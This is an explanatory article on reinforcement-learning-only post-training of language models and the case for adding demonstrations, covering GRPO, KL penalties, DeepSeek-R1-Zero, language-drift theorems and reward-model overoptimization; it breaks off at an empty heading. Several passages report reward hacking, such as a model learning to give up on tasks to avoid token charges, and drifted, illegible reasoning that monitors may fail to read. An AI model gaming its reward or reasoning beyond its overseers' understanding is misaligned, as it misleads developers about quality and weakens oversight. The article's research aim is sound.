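# Instability of reinforcement learning alone in language-model post-training, and the case for adding demonstrations

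## How do reinforcement learning and demonstrations train a language model?

Post-training is the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict general text. It has two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect demonstrations, which are worked answers by a human or a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers use both. Some have tried RL alone, with no demonstrations in post-training, which is also called "zero RL". This can fail in several different ways. The usual proposal is to add demonstrations, which address some of those failures much more directly than others.

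### The model as a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

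Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a complete answer of $T$ tokens and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2})\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the answer's tokens before it. One complete answer sampled during training is a rollout.

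Pre-training sets a language model's weights by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A model fresh from pre-training may follow an exam question with the answer or with another exam question, since both are plausible text. Microsoft AI (2026) writes that the earlier stages of training give its model MAI-Thinking-1 "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but do not determine how it should behave, how it should solve long tasks or how much computation it should spend on an answer. Reinforcement learning has to determine much of this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the second stage of training at the AI company Anthropic, where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants, among other things.

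The stages are no longer clearly separate, though. Lambert (2026), in the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts a stage of "mid-training" between pre-training and reinforcement learning. This stage uses the best web text plus written-out reasoning, and it overlaps heavily with SFT. Lambert finds it unclear whether a true base model, one that can hardly reason step by step in writing, still exists. This complicates the phrase "RL alone", because a run like the one behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known example, uses no demonstrations in post-training but may start from a model already trained on many worked solutions.

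### Learning from demonstrations

SFT minimizes a loss, a number that falls as the model improves at the task. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, define it as the negative log-probability of a demonstration given its prompt, averaged over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs. Token by token, that is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

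The loss is a sum because the probability of the whole answer is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training on this loss therefore raises the probability of the exact tokens in the demonstration, with most of the effect on tokens the model was unlikely to choose.

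The SFT formula doesn't account for the quality of a demonstration. A wrong demonstration influences the model as strongly as a right one, and a correct answer in different words earns no credit. SFT also shares a subtler weakness with older methods of imitating experts. During training the model always continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own. Errors therefore compound, because one mistake puts the model in a situation that no demonstration covered, where another mistake is more likely.

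### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning replaces the dataset of answers with a reward function $r(x,y)$, which gives any answer a number. The objective is the average reward of the policy's own rollouts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

It isn't obvious how to improve this by adjusting weights, since the reward may come from a pass/fail test that has no slope to follow. The trick is to differentiate the probabilities instead. For one prompt, $J$ is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$ over all possible answers, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Putting that in gives the policy gradient:

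$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is again an average over rollouts, so we can estimate it from a batch of them. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, Lambert reads the expression as the direction in which to change the weights to make an answer more likely, multiplied by a score for how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

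In practice, the score is usually an advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus the average reward it is compared with. If every answer to a prompt earns 7 or 8 points, training on raw rewards would raise the probability of every sampled answer, and the difference between a 7 and an 8 would be hard to distinguish from the noise of which answers happened to come up. Subtracting the average removes most of that noise.

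Jiang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, show that the SFT update is a policy-gradient update with an unusual reward: $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ if the rollout matches the demonstration exactly, and zero otherwise. Dividing by the probability keeps the update strong even when the policy rarely produces the demonstrated answer. Suppose exactly one answer to a problem is correct and the policy gives it a probability of one in a million. If that answer is in the demonstrations, SFT pushes toward it at full strength. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes in the same direction, but on average a million times more weakly, because the policy samples the answer only once in a million attempts. Much of the argument for adding demonstrations is based on this difference. However, reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct answer that nobody wrote down, which SFT cannot do.

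Hence the distinction between on-policy data, which is text sampled from the model in training, and off-policy data, which is text from any other source. Demonstrations are off-policy. So, strictly, are rollouts from a version of the model a few updates old. The policy-gradient formula is exact only for on-policy data, and the common algorithms therefore work from recent samples and do not keep a large store of old ones. (Feedback from a teacher need not be off-policy: in on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores each token of the student's own rollouts.)

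### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. This suits qualities such as tone or helpfulness, which nobody can write a test for. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Both kinds of reward only approximate what developers want, because the reward model estimates preferences from limited data and the program checks only what its programmers thought to check.

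OpenAI's InstructGPT, of March 2022, set the pattern for combining these pieces. OpenAI first fine-tuned a pre-trained model on human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers, and finally ran reinforcement learning against the reward model with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. Lambert's lecture presents these as the canonical three steps. The pattern included demonstrations from the start, and leaving them out was later considered experimental.

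### A worked example of GRPO

PPO needs to know what reward to expect from a prompt in order to compute advantages, and it trains yet another large network to predict this. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular choice for reasoning tasks, does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

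Suppose a model produces 8 rollouts for a mathematics problem, and a checker gives the 2 correct ones a reward of 1 and the other 6 a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so if a sound argument has an arithmetic slip in its last line, the update lowers the probability of the sound steps as well as the slip.

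A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If one rollout in 8 is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. If all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, however much computation the rollouts used. The same happens when all 8 succeed, but this matters less because the model had little left to learn from that prompt.

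### The KL penalty and entropy

Reward on its own places no limit on how far the policy may move. Developers therefore often add a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_0$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\right), \qquad \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

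KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy and the reference model agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives an answer four times the probability that the reference gives it, the logarithm of that ratio is about 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts about 0.14 from the answer's reward. Jiang and colleagues describe the penalty's purpose as primarily stability. The penalty is the same for useful and harmful departures of the same size. If SFT came first, the reference model is the one that SFT produced, so the demonstrations continue to influence the policy through the penalty throughout reinforcement learning.

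Entropy measures how much randomness the policy has at a given point in the text. Summing over every token $v$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$H = -\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A policy that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.69. If it gives one token 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is about 0.06, and if it is completely certain, the entropy is zero. Engineers usually track the average entropy over all positions in a batch of rollouts. Some decline is expected, because raising the probability of good answers lowers the probability of others. But GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it has little to learn from when a policy with almost no entropy produces 8 nearly identical answers.

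### How much computation reinforcement learning takes

Until recently reinforcement learning was a small addition to an expensive pre-trained model. Lambert's lecture compares the two stages for three models, in GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour):

| Model | Date | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | RL relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
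| Beam | October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

The American company Reflection AI trained Beam with more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on 10,500 chips, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's gains partly to "a large, unified RL run". The lab did not publish the number of chips it used in pre-training, so that ratio is the least certain of the three.

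The largest developers seem to have moved the same way. Lambert also reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that, between the first quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2026, pre-training's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computation falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates. GPU-hours also somewhat overstate reinforcement learning's share of the actual arithmetic, because chips spend much of a run sampling rollouts, which uses them less fully. Even after a generous correction for this, a failed run now wastes far more computation than it did in early 2025, when it would have wasted about a twentieth of the amount used for pre-training.

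### Five kinds of instability

Engineers often keep the word "instability" for runs whose numbers blow up. In the wider sense that matters for the case for demonstrations, it covers five separate failures:

1. Reward hacking: the policy earns reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. Reflection charged Beam for every unnecessary token, and its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model under a naive version of this penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up takes fewer tokens than working.
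2. Entropy collapse: the policy loses its randomness until it samples nearly the same answer each time.
3. Divergence: the updates become erratic or very large and performance falls apart, sometimes for good. One cause is training–inference mismatch, where the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same text.
4. Language drift: the model's written reasoning moves away from ordinary human language. A checker that looks only at the final answer does nothing to prevent this.
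5. Absence of any reward to learn from: every rollout fails, as in the GRPO group with no correct answers, and the policy stays as it was.

One failure can cause another. For instance, a collapsed policy that keeps repeating the same wrong answer also has no reward to learn from. But the failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another. A demonstration can supply a correct answer that the policy would never have sampled, but it can't remove a rounding difference between two pieces of software.

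## Can reinforcement learning alone produce a good reasoning model?

Reinforcement learning alone can produce a good reasoning model if a program can check the answers and the pre-trained model is already capable. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning and became very good at competition mathematics. But its reasoning was hard to read and it was weak at most other things. DeepSeek therefore added demonstrations when it built DeepSeek-R1, the version for general use.

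### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion weights. Guo, Yang and colleagues explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, September 2025) that they skipped SFT because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A checking program scored accuracy, as usual in RLVR. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of markers, separate from the answer, but did not score the reasoning itself. The team also chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in long runs.

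The run lasted 10,400 updates, each using 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. Average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both scores after training are far above the average human participant's score.

The model also reasoned at much greater length, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer report, the same team counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after update 8,000. Some of that late change may reflect a higher length limit, since the team doubled the maximum length of a rollout at update 8,200 and saw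 accuracy jump as a result.

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to follow, though, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one answer. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had learned mostly from text in those two languages, and the reward didn't depend on which one the model used. R1-Zero also followed instructions poorly. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, while DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had made from the same base model by conventional post-training, scored 86.1%.

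### From R1-Zero to R1

To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand "cold-start" demonstrations of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with the checker, plus a reward for language consistency: the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were correct reasoning answers sampled from the stage 2 model, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
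4. Reinforcement learning with the checker and with reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use led to reward hacking.

DeepSeek drew the cold-start demonstrations from R1-Zero's sampled answers, keeping the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The team describes the motive as "primarily product-driven". So these demonstrations mostly taught a writing style, and the reasoning in them came from reinforcement learning alone.

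Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL | After second SFT | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, competitive coding (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
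| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, user preference (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After the cold start, the model scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME and 30 points lower on the Chinese olympiad. Guo and colleagues blame the small size of the cold-start dataset. Later stages recovered the AIME loss, but R1-Zero still beat the final R1 by statistically significant margins on the olympiad and on graduate science. The large, lasting gains were in following instructions, pleasing users and coding. Demonstrations seem to have helped most with qualities that R1-Zero's reward did not measure.

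### Replications

Other groups soon repeated the recipe on smaller models. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists several open projects, including Hugging Face's Open-R1 and Berkeley's TinyZero, as well as a 7-billion-weight replication that reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. The training needn't be elaborate. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used ordinary PPO, a simple rule-based reward and no KL penalty. Its model, trained from Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen model, beat DeepSeek's own R1-Zero-style run on the same base model in a tenth of the training steps.

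DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on that base model had ended at 47.0% on AIME 2024. When the team instead fine-tuned the same base model on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, with no reinforcement learning, it reached 72.6%. Good demonstrations can therefore work much better than reinforcement learning alone for a smaller model, but generating them requires a stronger model.

The broadest test, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), applied RL alone to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using only about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. All ten improved. Average scores across six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 27.6% to 49.6% for Mistral-Small-24B and from 45.9% to 61.9% for Qwen-2.5-32B. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking appeared in almost none of the answers before training and in about half afterwards.

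The same experiments also produced clear failures. Mistral-7B's average rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, but Zeng and colleagues found that its answers contained gibberish in a mixture of languages. Its training collapsed on harder problems, where it rarely earned any reward. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the team deducted a point for answers in the wrong format. Adding demonstrations didn't reliably help. After SFT on about 15,000 short worked solutions, Mistral-Small-24B started better but ended RL with lower accuracy than it reached through RL alone, and more SFT lowered the final accuracy further.

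Reinforcement learning may not have acted alone in these runs, because Lambert's doubt about whether true base models still exist applies to nearly all of them. The DeepSeek team acknowledges that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Zeng and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 base models already checked their own work before any reinforcement learning, which they attribute to synthetic text in pre-training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) discusses the finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve at mathematics even when its rewards are random, whereas the OLMo 3 base model does not. A gain on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught it anything new.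 A gain on Mistral-Small-24B is better evidence, because that model showed almost no checking or backtracking beforehand, though it may well have been trained on examples of both.

### Is AlphaGo Zero a good precedent?

The strongest precedent for RL alone comes from the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with an untrained network and improved by playing against itself. *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* quotes a description of this technique as "more powerful than previous versions of AlphaGo". This suggests that language models might also do better without human examples, and DeepSeek skipped SFT for much the same reason.

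But R1-Zero started from a model that had learned from an enormous body of human text and could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems. In this respect it resembles the original AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero. A language model with no pretraining would produce random tokens and almost never earn a reward. Go avoids this problem because one side wins even when both players move at random, so self-play always produces some successes to learn from.

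The reward in Go is also exact, because the only aim is to win. A mathematics checker comes close to this for the final answer, but no program can determine whether an essay is good. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and for tasks without a reliable reward they used human-annotated demonstrations and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of updates. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Few uses of a language model resemble the setting to which *AlphaZe∗∗* attributes its success, two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the whole position.

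A language model also has far more options at each step, often a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, while a Go player can choose from at most 361 points or pass. Clay and colleagues add that a long conversation can easily involve over 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the best-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning.

The most interesting difference is in how the game-playing systems learn. *Chess AI* gives AlphaZero's loss, which, apart from a term that keeps the weights small, is:

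$$(w - v)^2 - \sum_a s_a \log p_a$$

Here $w$ is the result of the game (+1, 0 or −1) and $v$ is the network's prediction of it. For each move $a$, $p_a$ is the network's probability, and $s_a$ is the probability after a search through possible continuations. The sum has the same form as the SFT loss, except that the demonstration comes from the search. AlphaZero imitates an improved version of its own play at every move. R1-Zero had no such search, and every token in a rollout shared one score. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that a system can learn without human demonstrations, but much weaker evidence that it can learn without anything to imitate.

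*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. So learning from reward alone need not lead to concepts that are foreign to humans. But nobody needs to read AlphaZero's reasoning, whereas a language model reasons in text that people want to understand, and a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep that text understandable.

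### How far can the language drift?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turn this worry into mathematics. They split the model's output into its reasoning $z$ and its final answer $y$, and suppose that some fixed distribution $P_H$ describes what people would write in response to a prompt $x$. Language drift is then the average divergence of the policy from that distribution:

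$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\left(P_H(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The KL penalty averages over text that the policy writes, but this measure averages over text that people write. Drift is therefore large when the policy gives very little probability to things a person might say. If the policy gives a human solution a thousandth of the probability that $P_H$ gives it, the logarithm of the ratio is about 6.9. Lost variety also counts as drift. A policy that always writes the same flawless English solution has infinite drift, because it gives every other human solution a probability of zero.

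Theorem 1 covers RLVR runs in which the average reward never falls. For any starting model $\pi_0$, the drift over all such runs has no upper limit:

$$\sup \text{LD}(\pi_n) = \infty$$

The proof constructs a series of policies that get steadily stranger:

$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right)\pi^*$$

The policy $\pi^*$ always writes the reasoning that people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. At $n = 999$, the mixture follows $\pi^*$ 99.9% of the time. As $n$ grows, the reward never falls, because it depends only on the answers, but the probability of any ordinary reasoning shrinks towards zero.

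Theorem 2 gives the contrasting result for SFT. If the loss on a fixed distribution of demonstrations never rises, some finite number $\gamma$ limits the drift:

$$\sup \text{LD}(\pi_n) \le \gamma < \infty$$

A policy that abandoned human language would assign very low probabilities to the demonstrations, which would raise its loss. This limits how far the policy can drift, but the limit could still be enormous, because it depends on how closely the demonstrations match human language and how well the starting model fits them.

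Theorem 3 concerns the price of limiting drift. For every limit $\epsilon$ there is a looser limit $\delta$ that allows a higher average reward $R$:

$$\max_{\text{LD}(\pi) \le \delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\text{LD}(\pi) \le \epsilon} R(\pi)$$

Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable without hurting performance, which is more than the proof shows. The policy with the highest reward never gives a wrong answer, whereas people sometimes do, and this alone makes its drift infinite. Even a model that reasoned in perfect English would count as infinitely drifted if it were always right. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift may lie entirely in the answers, but they argue that if a model writes the mistaken reasoning typical of people and then gives the right answer, its words must have changed meaning. But Theorem 3 does not rule out a model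 that writes new, correct reasoning in ordinary English.

### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Theorem 1 holds for any starting model, even one fine-tuned on a million perfectly clear demonstrations. Demonstrations given only before reinforcement learning can move the starting point closer to human language, but they put no limit on the drift that follows.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar problem in an experiment on a 7-billion-weight model that had already learned from R1's demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, the model's language consistency gradually got worse. Adding the language-consistency reward kept consistency stable, with similar results in mathematics and slightly worse results in coding.

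Demonstrations might do more if training on them continued during reinforcement learning. The proof of Theorem 2 needs only that the loss on the demonstrations does not rise, so it would also cover any reinforcement learning run that kept that loss from rising. A KL penalty, which Theorem 1 leaves out, is another possible restraint. R1-Zero had one, but it was weak ($\beta = 0.001$), and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates. Such a penalty would slow drift without tying the model to its original language.

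### What happens in practice

Theorem 1 shows that badly drifted runs exist, but not how often they occur in real training. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples, and a policy that starts with ordinary language will almost never sample the strangest possible reasoning. Sullivan and Koller also cite earlier evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They therefore propose the narrower hypothesis that drift appears when a task is new to the model, because searching for new behavior also produces new ways of writing.

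To test this, they trained three small base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They trained each model separately with SFT and RLVR, using five random seeds for each method. Before this training, the models often answered the question and then kept generating new ones. Qwen's first or last answer was correct 61% of the time, so it could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama's was correct only 8% of the time and Gemma's only 3%, so they had to learn something new.

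Because nobody has access to $P_H$, Sullivan and Koller measured drift indirectly. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points and had three other models guess its final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's own answer, right or wrong. In the table, a negative gap means that the RLVR reasoning was harder for these models to follow than the SFT reasoning. The gaps are areas under a curve across the ten cut-off points.

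| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after SFT | Gap, best versions | Gap, similar accuracy | Gap, sibling readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.56 |

The results fit the hypothesis. RLVR made the reasoning harder to follow in the two models for which the task was new, but made almost no difference in the one for which it was familiar. The gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, so a difference in accuracy doesn't fully explain it.

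This test is small, with one dataset and only one model in the familiar group, and Qwen may differ from the others in ways unrelated to familiarity. The measure is also imperfect, because wordier reasoning reaches the useful calculation later and so looks harder to follow when cut short. Several of the published RLVR examples are wordy in this way, and their drift is mild. In one, Llama calls the price of grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog" but still gets the sum right. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested Theorem 3. DeepSeek's slight loss in coding suggests that making a model's language readable can reduce its performance only slightly.

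### Why readable reasoning matters for oversight

Developers can read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, to anticipate its actions. Drift makes this harder. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of reasoning from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by the testing organization METR. It contains lines such as "Ear illusions." They also cite Jose (2025), who removed the illegible parts of frontier models' reasoning and found that performance fell considerably. This suggests that the illegible text helped the models perform, so a monitor that skips it may miss something important.

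In the last column of the table, the readers were sibling models, trained by the same method on the same data with different random seeds. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR siblings understood one another less well than the SFT siblings did, which suggests that each RLVR run had drifted in a different direction. Training a monitor in the same way as the model it monitors may therefore not be enough for it to understand that model. Sullivan and Koller expect the most drift on new and difficult tasks, for which developers also have the fewest demonstrations.

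Reasoning that is pleasant to read isn't enough to make a good reasoning model either. DeepSeek's cold-start demonstrations taught R1 to reason in a conversational first person, using "I" where R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. The team warns that this style may earn "unwarranted trust from users", because it mostly reflects DeepSeek's choices about how the reasoning should sound.

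## Why does reinforcement learning exploit flaws in its reward?

Any imperfect reward can lead to the reward hacking that DeepSeek saw with R1's preference rewards. An answer can score highly because it is good or because its reward is too high for its quality, and the policy-gradient update is the same in both cases. As training continues, more of the score can therefore come from errors in the reward, and eventually the answers may get worse while the score keeps rising.

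### Why high scores contain errors

Suppose an answer's score $\hat{X}$ is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. An answer with an unusually high score probably has above-average quality and also a lucky error. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat{x}$ is:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

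When quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better than average, and the other 1.5 points are error. Picking the answer with the best of many noisy scores is enough to cause this overestimate, even without a sophisticated policy.

This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that independent noise of this sort cannot explain the worst outcomes, because in the formula quality still rises with the score, just more slowly than the score suggests. The errors must become systematic for quality to fall, as the policy moves away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Their example is length. If longer answers were always better in its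 training data, the reward model may score every longer answer higher, even at lengths where extra text no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in other experiments write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

### The overoptimization law

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters, because measuring the effect with people would have required an enormous number of ratings. They treated the gold model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels and ran PPO against these proxies with no KL penalty. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track the true reward throughout.

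The true reward first rose and then fell. Its path fitted a simple formula, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting policy has a reward of zero by definition. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early gain, and $\beta$ controls how strongly overoptimization later reduces the reward. Setting the derivative, $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The reward returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$.

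For $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true reward peaks at $d = e \approx 2.7$ and returns to zero at $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$. The last column below repeats the calculation with a slightly smaller $\beta$:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence $d^2$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.5$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
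| 7.4 | 55 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 12.2 | 148 | −3.05 | 0 |

In the third column, a policy at $d = 7.4$ is no better than it was before reinforcement learning, and at larger $d$ it is worse. An engineer who saw only the proxy score would not notice the problem.

The smaller $\beta$ represents a better reward model. Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. In the table, cutting $\beta$ by a fifth raises the peak by about a third and moves it further out, but a decline still follows. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

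A larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster, although the researchers had expected it to. The true reward of a policy with 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as that of a policy with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and true rewards was about as large. All the policies had first gone through SFT on human demonstrations, so overoptimization can occur even after that stage.

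The law also suggests that replacing the reward model during training would help. If a developer collects fresh comparisons and trains a new reward model $k$ times, so that each model guides $1/k$ of the total distance, the law predicts an extra reward of $\beta d \log k$. With four rounds, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 2.7$, that adds about 1.9 to the 1.36 in the table. This calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

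### What later work found about the law

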